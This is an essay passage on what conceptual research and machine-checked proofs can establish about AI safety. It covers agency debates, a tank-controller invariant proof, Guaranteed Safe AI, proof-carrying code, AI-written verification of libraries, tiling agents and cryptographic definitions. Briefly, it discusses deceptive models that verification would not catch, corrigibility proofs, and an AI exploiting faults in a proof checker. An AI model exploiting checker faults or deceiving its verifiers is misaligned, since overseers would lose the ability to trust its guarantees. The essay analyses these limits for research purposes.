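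The commenter also argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Someone called aysja answered with a list of fundamental ideas that came largely from thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that just counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were. The commenter replied that ideas like Einstein's succeeded because other people later tested them, and that the purpose of experiments is to discard failures.

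Both are partly right. The list shows that someone can find an important concept by thinking alone, but not that they could also have told, by thinking alone, which of their concepts was the important one. Anyone assessing deconfusion needs to know which one it is.

The commenter's most practical objection was that agents are already available to study. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and researchers can run cheap experiments on current AI models. The commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it implies nothing about humans or current models. The commenter also suggested that Altair might need data on how far the systems people want to align behave like agents, which humans do only in some ways.

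Altair replied that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. "But I don't even have one yet", he wrote after a little over three years, adding that he would not be surprised to need a few more. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists struggle to test because it concerns extreme energies. Altair answered that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

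That is a significant commitment, and it is in tension with the essay's claim that current models don't show the phenomenon. The two are consistent only if existing systems are useless for finding the theory but good enough for testing it. This could be true, but it means Altair has accepted the prediction test and is asking for more time.

Cole Wyeth, another commenter, cited a prediction about Solomonoff induction, the ideal forecasting method behind AIXI's preference for shorter programs. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at the same kind of forecasting without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. Wyeth called the connection very loose. One would also expect this result from any system that is good at spotting patterns, so it does little to support this theory in particular.

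Mateusz Bagiński at first doubted that researchers could understand agents without experiments, but Altair's comparison with Turing persuaded him that they could. He still thought agency might resemble biology, where an observation often comes first. Biologists had noticed that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. When Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived that power from the way branching networks supply a body, they already knew the figure they had to explain. Bagiński thinks people will only find out what form a theory of agents takes by looking.

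Ngo, whose older writing the anonymous commenter had quoted against Altair, said in the thread that he had changed his mind. In 2018 he had coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for a view he then doubted. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Rice's wiki, describes it as the view that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can build on that definition indefinitely. Biological fitness is also a useful idea, but it has no such simple, general formula. Ngo now holds something very close to the view he once criticised, but he didn't point to any test that had settled the matter.

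### Is "agent" the right concept?

Everyone in that thread was arguing about how to study agency. In the 2026 slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks whether agents are a good abstraction at all and, if so, what the word means. Conitzer also asks whether people move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models, and leaves both questions open.

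Most of the signs of success could appear even if agency is the wrong concept. Researchers could remove the paradoxes from their definition of an agent, agree on it and teach it to students, and still have a clear account of something that no AI system resembles. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give some reason to worry about this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They find technical and conceptual problems with both of the usual ways to identify a system's goals, which are watching its behaviour and looking for goals in its internal workings. For example, a robot that has brought its owner coffee every morning may have the goal of delivering coffee or the goal of pleasing its owner, and its behaviour fits either. If a system's goals depend on who is observing it, independent researchers have no reason to converge on the same account of them.

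Conitzer's other question makes the prediction test harder to use. A commenter on the continental philosophy post had ended a talk in Tokyo with questions that anyone with a general theory of agents should be able to answer, such as whether ChatGPT uses anything like logical induction when it produces a word, and how Gemini updates its beliefs. The commenter wondered why nobody was applying the theories in this way, and thought that finding out why they failed would be as interesting as success. Others objected that an AI might invent a new kind of AI unlike today's. One reply was that current systems are still worth studying because they will influence which kind comes next. Neither side showed how much of what is learned from current systems would apply to later ones.

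Some conceptual work avoids the problem because it needs no theory of agency. Conitzer's slides include a result by Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues about AI assistants. Suppose one person asks how to make a coworker unhappy, and another fears that a coworker is planning this and asks what to expect. A full answer to the second question also answers the first, and a malicious person can pretend to be the worried one. So an assistant can't do all three of these things: help well-meaning people as much as possible, hold something back from ill-meaning people, and ignore who is asking. A stranger can follow this argument quickly, and a developer can use it to decide which of the three to give up.

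### A fair interim test

A fair test of an unfinished theory must be able to distinguish sound ideas from merely elegant ones early on, without requiring a working product or evidence about machines that don't exist. "Goal-directed" is a good word to try such a test on.

The researchers would write down their confusion before resolving it. They might list systems, such as a thermostat, a chess program, an ant colony and a chatbot that books flights, for which they contradict one another or themselves about whether the system has goals. That record of people getting it wrong would address Soares's complaint that the answer sounds obvious afterwards.

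Next they would need a definition that works for more than one purpose. In the discussion under Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, a commenter says that finding a good definition usually requires considering at least three different uses. The uses should differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. A definition written for chess programs and never tried on people would not qualify.

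Then the researchers would give the definition to people who didn't help write it, along with systems that weren't on the original list. Working separately, these people should agree with one another more than a similar group given only the ordinary English word. People would have to do the judging, since AI systems are still poor judges of alignment research.

Researchers could agree on a definition and still share a mistake, so they should also say in advance what evidence would count against it. For goal-directedness, they could use the prediction about convergent subgoals. If a system scores near zero on goal-directedness but still gathers resources or avoids being switched off, the definition has failed, and they should say so publicly.

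A definition that passed would deserve more work, though nobody should yet rely on it in a first critical try. Altair says he has no theory to submit. But he could already write down what confuses him and what would show that the confusion was gone, so that other people could check in a few years.

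## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof establishes only that every behaviour of a system model *M* satisfies a specification *S*, both of which somebody has to write first. A behaviour is one complete history that the model's rules allow. A small program checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. A computer can therefore decide whether a formal proof is correct, regardless of who wrote it or why, but it can't decide whether a definition of "goal-directed" is a good one.

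### A tank with a slow pump

Suppose a tank supplies water to a building, and its owner wants the level to stay between 40 and 60 centimetres. A controller reads the level once a minute and switches the pump on if the level is below 50 centimetres and off otherwise. The pump takes a minute to respond to each command. When running, it adds 5 centimetres a minute. People in the building draw off an unpredictable amount, up to 3 centimetres a minute.

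To model this, let *h* be the level in whole centimetres at the start of a minute. Let *p* be 1 if the pump runs during that minute and 0 if it doesn't, and let *d* be the amount people draw.

- **Start:** *h* = 50 and *p* = 0.
- **Next level:** *h* + 5*p* − *d*, where *d* is 0, 1, 2 or 3.
- **Next pump setting:** 1 if *h* < 50, and 0 otherwise.

The specification is that 40 ≤ *h* ≤ 60 at the start of every minute. Testing could never cover every case, because people can draw water in 4^60 (more than 10^36) different ways in a single hour.

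The proof that the level stays within the bounds has to use the fact that the pump runs only if the level was below 50 a minute earlier. Without that fact, we can show that the level starts within the bounds, but not that any minute which begins within them also ends within them. If the level is 60 and the pump is running, the tank is within the bounds, but a minute later the level could be 65, which is outside them. The fact about the pump rules out that state, so the real controller never gets into it.

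It can do so through an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. One invariant that works is that the level is between 44 and 54 whenever the pump is on, and between 47 and 59 whenever it is off. The starting state satisfies this, which leaves four cases to check.

| Pump now | Level now | Level a minute later | Pump then | Levels the invariant allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
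| On | 44 to 49 | 46 to 54 | On | 44 to 54 |
| On | 50 to 54 | 52 to 59 | Off | 47 to 59 |
| Off | 47 to 49 | 44 to 49 | On | 44 to 54 |
| Off | 50 to 59 | 47 to 59 | Off | 47 to 59 |

The invariant therefore always holds, and the level always stays within 44 to 59. Those four rows cover every possible pattern of water use, including those nobody has tried.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Anyone who can add and subtract can check the table, but finding the numbers 44, 54, 47 and 59 takes some thought. Programmers have the same trouble when verifying loops, the parts of a program that repeat. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier that does much of the proving automatically. Still, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which most software developers have never learned to write. The same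 article cites CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explain the general reason in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are about a million strings of length 20, but checking any one of them means reading just 20 symbols. MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of just 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

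A prover who can think of a useful halfway point makes the search much easier. Finding two binary strings of length 10 separately means searching about two thousand candidates, instead of about a million for a single string of length 20. Much of the skill in proving things is finding such intermediate statements, and language models have become good at it.

This difference between finding and checking is why people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the argument to AI of any intelligence, because no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. This holds as long as the axioms are consistent and the checker has no faults that a clever system could exploit.

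### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted. For the tank, it includes the following.

- **The checker and the computer it runs on.** A fault in either could let a bad proof through.
- **The axioms.** Here these are the ordinary rules of arithmetic and logic.
- **The system model.** The pump adds exactly 5 centimetres a minute, the sensor is accurate, and nobody ever draws more than 3. A burst pipe would break the last assumption without making the proof incorrect.
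- **The specification.** It covers the water level and nothing else, so a tank full of poison would satisfy it.

Readers don't have to trust the proof itself or whoever found it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The checker can't verify that the model matches the real program or that the specification is what people wanted, so a correct proof can still mislead anyone who hasn't examined both.

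A proof about a program's source code may also take the compiler for granted. A computer runs the instructions that the compiler makes from the source code, and compilers have bugs. One solution is to verify the compiler, as CompCert's developers did. Another is to prove things about the compiled program directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two reasons for doing so: nobody then has to trust the compiler, and the same method works for programs written in many different languages. Such a proof still depends on a model of how the chip carries out each instruction and how the operating system treats a running program.

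### From a tank to the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this method to AI. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Dalrymple worked at ARIA, the British funding agency. The paper argues that testing alone can't give enough assurance about a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

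Their approach has three parts, and each has a counterpart in the tank example.

The **world model** serves as *M*. It describes mathematically what would happen in the world as a result of anything the AI might output. Without one, people can prove things about an AI's outputs but not about how those outputs affect anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A machine-learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

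People are the hardest part of the world to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and probably one that nobody could understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what people *might* do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring the proof to cover everything on the list. The tank model treats its water users this way. The method is sound, but a longer list makes fewer things provable. If people could draw 6 centimetres a minute, the tank could run dry even with the pump on, so no proof would exist.

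The **safety specification** corresponds to *S*. Engineers already write specifications for limited purposes, such as preventing a robot from colliding with things or keeping a drone within a safe region. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost anything, and people disagree about what harm is. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* is harmful would avoid some of these problems, but then someone needs a reliable way to find out what it believes. The highest level on the paper's scale is a specification that captures everything people might want in every situation.

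The **verifier** supplies the guarantee, which at best is a proof that the AI meets the specification for all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation or, in some cases, an estimate of that limit which becomes accurate with more computation.

They define success precisely. A system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it, on three conditions:

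1. The specification expresses how much risk society will accept, and ideally people decide this together.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative assurance that the AI satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.
3. The world model covers every possible future effect of the AI and its surroundings that matters to the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of caution, by allowing for more than could really happen.

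This definition doesn't require the AI to have good goals or anyone to understand how it works. The guarantee can apply to individual outputs. The first condition is important because a quantitative guarantee can still allow too much risk. Proving that the chance of disaster is at most 30 percent would be a real mathematical achievement, but no sensible society would accept that much risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* at one in a million, that gives about 90 percent after 100,000 steps. But *ε* is hard to determine, because its value depends on facts about the world that no proof can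 settle.

They also reply that an AI could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems to me the weaker answer.

 It shows at most that a very capable AI could have such a model, and people need one that they can audit themselves.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro have a more drastic plan because they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily. Neural networks would still do the learning, but the powerful AI systems that people deploy would generally be ordinary software that contains the learned knowledge and comes with a proof.

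The idea of proof-carrying code dates from George Necula's work in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that it meets a stated specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient needs to trust only the checker and the specification, and not the supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the knowledge and methods the program needs.
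2. Write the specification.
3. Write code to meet it.
4. Prove that the code does meet it.

They want AI to do most of this. People would still do the second step, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

The third step is a serious obstacle, because nobody knows how to turn everything a large network has learned into readable code. The network might write down what it knows, as a scientist does, or other AI systems might extract the knowledge by mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that the first route may work only for an AI that is already as capable as a human, which some researchers think would be too late. That is a large gap in the plan for anyone worried about the first critical try.

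The other half of the plan is hardware that will not run any program without a valid proof. The plan also includes "provable contracts", rules built into secure devices that allow a physical action only if a condition is met. For instance, a machine that makes DNA would not start until it received a proof that the product was safe. Governments would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in such checks.

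Success here means that the only artificial general intelligence anyone ever deploys is proof-carrying code, on hardware that runs only such code. This standard is much higher than that of Dalrymple and colleagues, which a single AI system could meet even if every other system in the world remained unsafe.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI safety requires formal proof. A computer has only finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The logic is sound, but it concerns whether a proof *exists*, and a system can be safe even if its shortest safety proof is far too long for anyone to find. Lacking a proof therefore means having no guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

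### What AI had verified by late 2026

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI was not yet good enough at proving programs correct for their plan, but soon would be. Progress since then has been fast.

In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported results on two tasks. In the easier one, the AI receives a finished program and has to prove that the program meets its specification. Success rates rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. In the harder one, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person writes only the specification, and the AI writes both the program and the proof. The AI succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, 44 percent in the programming language Rust and 27 percent in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. It probably did better in Dafny partly because Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically.

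A success rate of 82 percent means that in the other 18 percent of cases the AI produced nothing the checker would accept, so the user knew that it had failed.

A year later, companies were verifying software that people use. The AI company Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification firm, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, in which the company's AI model Claude wrote the proofs.

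The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into specifications by replacing "these inputs didn't cause a crash" with "no input can cause a crash". They did this for 239 of these programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorem for each program is that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The system model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V chip running Linux.

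OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. It says a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. In some cases Claude had to fix the code first, because a program with a bug that makes it crash can't be proved never to crash.

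The theorems don't cover programs that run several threads at once, programs that load other code while running, or faults in real chips. They also establish little about whether a library does its job, since one that never crashed but always gave the wrong answer could satisfy them.

For comparison, Anthropic says that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Tolmach and Klaus put seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. Comparing the 123 libraries with those 20 person-years therefore exaggerates the speed-up, though it must still be very large.

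Claude also proved some stronger properties in the same project. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. But nobody had proved that Python's standard interpreter matched that description, so the researchers had to test whether the description was accurate. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the exceptions were known edge cases.

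Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic published what Leip believes is the first proof to cover the whole run of a standard Linux program on x86, the chip design in most desktop computers and servers. That design is harder to model than RISC-V.

In November, researchers at Google DeepMind addressed a more demanding kind of property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents verified parts of libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

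The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. A person who wants to know what the proof establishes can read those 26,000 lines and let the checker verify the rest, though that is still far more to read than a 300-line checker. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof applies to a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, so it doesn't cover the whole library or the whole app.

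### Which properties, and of what?

Anthropic, Zellic and DeepMind could all describe their software as "formally verified", although they proved very different things. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase on its own. To be accurate, Keles argues, they should say which *properties* of which *object* someone has verified, and list the proof's assumptions.

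A machine-checked proof might be about a design on paper, the source code, the compiled program, or a model that an AI wrote after reading the code. It might show that the program never crashes, keeps a secret, or does everything its specification requires. The phrase "machine-checked proof" alone doesn't distinguish the proof for seL4 from a proof of something trivial.

Keles says this mattered less when proofs were rare. Researchers spent years on each one and had reputations to protect, so others assumed they had chosen properties worth proving. Reviewers examined the work closely, and other researchers built on it. Even so, seL4 and CompCert turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and reviewers can't keep up.

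A bug report is much easier to assess than a proof, because anyone can try the input that is said to cause the failure. A proof claims that no input causes a failure, and a mistake anywhere in the trusted base can undermine that claim. Keles notes that people now respond to new Lean proofs by asking whether a language model might have exploited a fault in Lean's checker.

Some software also has no complete specification to meet. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but no formula defines a good seat. The closer software is to its users, the harder it is to specify completely.

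The proofs in these projects don't cover an AI system's goals. Claude wrote the proofs about the 123 libraries, but they aren't about Claude. Engineers could use the same methods to prove that the program that runs a language model never crashes and does all its arithmetic correctly. But whatever goals the model has come from the billions of numbers that training produced, and the program would run a deceptive model as well as an honest one.

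Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by proving that an AI's outputs have acceptable effects, whatever its goals are. This requires a world model that includes the people those outputs affect, but the models used in the 2026 library proofs describe a chip and an operating system.

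## Can one piece of mathematics supply both clarity and proof?

Proving anything about an AI's aims first requires a mathematical definition of what it means for a system to have aims, or to have none. Using the same mathematics to show that a real system fits the definition would save much work. Cryptographers have done both for secrecy. Some of the best-known theorems about safe AI mostly clarify ideas, although they appear to do both.

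### An agent that builds its successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, about an AI that can build a new version of itself. An agent "tiles" if it would approve the construction of a very similar agent with the same goals, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern on a floor. They treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent. Someone who attached stronger arms to themselves to build a road would, in effect, be creating a stronger agent with similar goals and letting it take their place.

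The first agent, A, and its successor, B, reason in the same formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that covers at least ordinary arithmetic. Each takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Building B is an action, so A must first find a proof in T that building B is safe.

A can't simply list B's future actions and check them one by one. B may be worth building precisely because it will find proofs that A would never find, in situations that A can't foresee. So A has to reason about B in general:

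1. B acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A can confirm this by reading B's program.
2. So for anything B does, a proof in T exists that it is safe.
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So anything B does is safe, and A may build it.

Most people would accept this argument, but A has to carry it out inside T, where step 3 is not available. If □*P* means "there is a proof of *P* in T", then step 3 requires T to prove □*P* → *P* whenever *P* states that one of B's actions is safe. By Löb's theorem, which also explained the puzzle of the two banknotes, T proves □*P* → *P* only if it already proves *P*. This restriction, called the Löbian obstacle, means that A can rely on B's proofs only for actions that A can already prove safe in T without mentioning those proofs.

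Löb's theorem follows quickly from Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a consistent theory of this sort can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □*P* → *P*. Adding "*P* is false" to T as a new axiom gives an enlarged theory, which proves that T contains no proof of *P*. The new axiom produces a contradiction only if T proves *P*, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves *P*.

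A's designers also can't just make T prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*. T would then prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 0 = 1.

Designers could give B the theory T and give its parent, A, a stronger theory made of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve B, but B can't approve a successor that also uses T, so it has to settle for something weaker. If A starts with a hundred such axioms, each building on the last, it can have a line of a hundred descendants, each able to prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but said these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They extended their results to environments that an agent knows only in part, and very crudely to probabilities. How a self-modifying agent with uncertain beliefs should make decisions remained open.

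### What the tiling proofs were for

The imaginary agents look for proofs that their actions are safe, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove theorems about the agents. None of these proofs is about a real AI. Yudkowsky said they used formal logic because logicians already had good tools for studying theories that reason about themselves. He called formal logic a poor fit for most of the real world outside a computer chip, though he thought something like proof might one day stop small risks from adding up over many self-modifications.

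Yudkowsky compared the work to describing a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a program is very far from Deep Blue, but anyone who can't describe it must be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and has no hope of writing a practical one. He admitted that nobody could be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

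The concept in this case is trust in a successor. The mathematics shows that an agent which insists on proof can't apply the rule "accept anything that meets my own standard of proof." This impossibility proof made the concept clearer, because the rule sounds like a sensible account of trust and people arguing in ordinary words could have gone on believing it for years.

A reader of the draft doubted that a chain of near-copies was the right model. The reader compared self-improvement to getting longer arms, which someone could do by repeatedly grafting on slivers of tissue or by growing a new pair in a laboratory and swapping them in all at once. Self-improving AI seemed more likely to resemble the second method. One reply was that some changes will be large and others small, and that neither kind should force the agent to change its goals or the mathematics it believes. The obstacle arises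 whenever the successor relies on a theory at least as strong as the agent's own, however much the successor differs from the agent in other ways.

Later work suggests that the obstacle comes from the demand for proof, not from trust itself. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gets basic tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in future, rather than that the future actions are safe. In the argument above, A would stop at step 2. Payor says the idea is old. A forum commenter had suggested something similar, in which A checks only that B acts on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. These agents could never improve their logic, and the commenter wondered whether that was too great a drawback. Somebody still has to believe that what T proves is true, but the first agent's builders can do that because they don't have to reason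 inside T.

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence. So the 2013 paper made the problem of trusting a successor much clearer, but part of the difficulty it found came from the logic it used.

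### A definition of secrecy

Before the 1980s, cryptographers had a rough idea of what it meant for encryption to be secure, but the obvious definitions don't work. "Nobody can recover the message" is too weak, because a scheme could satisfy it while revealing half the message. "The encrypted text contains no information about the message" is too strong for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the key's owner can decrypt. The encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so someone with unlimited time could always recover it.

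Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) instead limited the eavesdropper's time. Under its definition of security, an eavesdropper who can efficiently work out something about a message from its encrypted form could also have worked it out efficiently without seeing the encrypted form. "Efficiently" here means within the same kind of time limit that Garrabrant and colleagues later put on the traders in logical induction.

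This definition rules out any public-key encryption scheme that turns the same message into the same encrypted text every time. Suppose a stockbroker using such a scheme always sends either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the message sent. This works however hard the scheme is to decrypt, so secure public-key encryption has to involve chance.

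Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that does, and it encrypts one binary digit at a time. In a toy version, the owner of the key chooses two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and keeps them secret. The owner publishes their product, 77, and the number 6, chosen because no square number leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7 or by 11.

- **To send a 0**, the sender picks a random number, squares it and sends the remainder after division by 77. If the random number is 10, the square is 100 and the remainder is 23.
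- **To send a 1**, the sender multiplies the square by 6 before dividing. With 10 again, that gives 600, and the remainder is 61.

The owner divides each number received by 7. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing the square number 9, so the message was 0. Dividing 61 by 7 leaves 5, which no square number does, so the message was 1. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the two primes has to work out whether any square number leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Anyone can do this for a small number like 77, but nobody has published an efficient method for the product of two very large primes.

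Goldwasser and Micali proved that if this problem about squares is hard, an efficient eavesdropper can't extract any information about the message. This holds for any set of possible messages, however likely each one is. The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could learn something about the message could use the same method to solve the problem. The difficulty of the problem is still an assumption.

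The definition is the conceptual part, and the reduction is the proof. In this case, clarity and proof support each other, because the definition specified what cryptographers had to prove, and the scheme and its proof showed that a practical program could meet such a demanding definition under a plausible assumption.

Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, credits definitions more than new algorithms, proofs or technologies with changing cryptography. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, adds that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and suspects that definitions could change other fields too. An invented definition can be exact without covering everything people need. Goldwasser and Micali's definition covers only eavesdroppers who listen, so it doesn't rule out tampering. Anybody who intercepts the encrypted digit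 and multiplies it by 6 can turn a 0 into a 1 without reading it.

### Cryptographers turn to AI

Shafi Goldwasser now hopes to repeat this success through the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. She founded it with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it.

The founders accept that testing is crucial for finding failures, but point out that it can't show that an important class of failures is absent. They want people to specify safety properties first, then build mechanisms whose guarantees anyone can analyse before deployment. They also plan to study whether a guarantee about one part still holds when that part joins a larger system of models, tools, people and institutions.

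RESI expects to start on the systems before finishing the definitions. The founders expect the work to go as it has in cryptography, where researchers can discover which concept they needed by inventing a protocol, or restate a problem after proving that something is impossible. AI safety already has small impossibility results, such as the one in Conitzer's slides about three demands that no AI assistant can meet at once.

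Secrecy had two advantages that safety may lack. First, Goldwasser and Micali designed the encryption scheme they proved a theorem about, and it consists of a few lines of arithmetic, whereas the behaviour of current AI comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Second, their definition of secrecy assumes nothing about the world except a limit on the eavesdropper's computing time, but whether an AI's advice does harm depends on what people do with it.

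The method should work best where a safety question resembles a cryptographic one. Verification and delegation are among the institute's possible first topics, and cryptographers already know how a weak computer can check some kinds of claims made by a much more powerful computer it doesn't trust. People who want to use a very capable AI's work are in a similar position.

On its website, the institute answers the question of whether this will be fast enough with "It has to be". That gives a reason to hurry but no evidence that hurrying will work. The founders add that fields such as cryptography have moved quickly once the right people worked on the right questions, that AI tools will help, and that partial results can be useful. The institute has not yet settled the topics of its working groups, and it describes the whole project as a bet.

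### Proofs at both ends

In a forum exchange with a critic of safety proofs, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, described a longer route from theory to a working system. The critic thought that any plan to prove corrigibility (roughly, that a system accepts correction and shutdown) for something like MuZero was doomed. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. The critic also thought that proofs about simpler stand-ins couldn't give reliable guarantees about large models, largely because realistic assumptions about people and their biases are so hard to write down. But the critic agreed that success would require people to be able to state theorems about AGI.

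Kosoy thought they disagreed more about degree than about kind. Developers could choose designs for ease of proof as well as performance. Some properties may hold for a whole class of designs, and a proof about that class would cover the large systems in it. Theorists might not need a detailed model of human bias if people belong to a useful class of agents with a simple description.

Kosoy's sequence has four stages, and what people learn at each stage can send them back to an earlier one.

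1. **Theoretical models.** Researchers prove things about idealised agents.
2. **Phenomenological models.** They combine the theory with experiments to get models that describe real systems better.
3. **Engineering.** Developers keep track of the differences between the models and reality, and make sure that each difference is small enough or doesn't matter.
4. **Testing.** Developers use many methods, including formal verification. Given what the earlier tests have shown, each new test should be safe to run even if the system has bugs.

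The theorems in the first stage supply concepts, and formal verification in the last stage supplies proofs about a built program. The two may concern different properties. A theorist might prove that an idealised agent never resists correction, while an engineer proves that a stop command halts every process on a machine. To treat the engineer's result as a case of the theorist's, somebody has to show that the differences between the agent and the machine don't matter. In Kosoy's sequence that is done through experiment and engineering, so clarity and proof come from two pieces of mathematics with a lot of other work in between.

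The rule about safe testing suits people worried about a first critical try, because it forbids looking for a fault with a test that would be deadly if the fault existed. But following the rule requires knowing which tests are safe, and that depends on the models from the earlier stages being right.

Kosoy also suggested that an AI could produce some of the proofs while it runs. A large part that works by rules of thumb would make proposals and prove each one safe, and a small, trustworthy part would check the proof before the proposal was carried out. Agent A follows much the same rule. The Löbian obstacle could come back if a proposal replaced the trustworthy part with an improved version that follows the same rule.

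### A predictor with no stake in the answer

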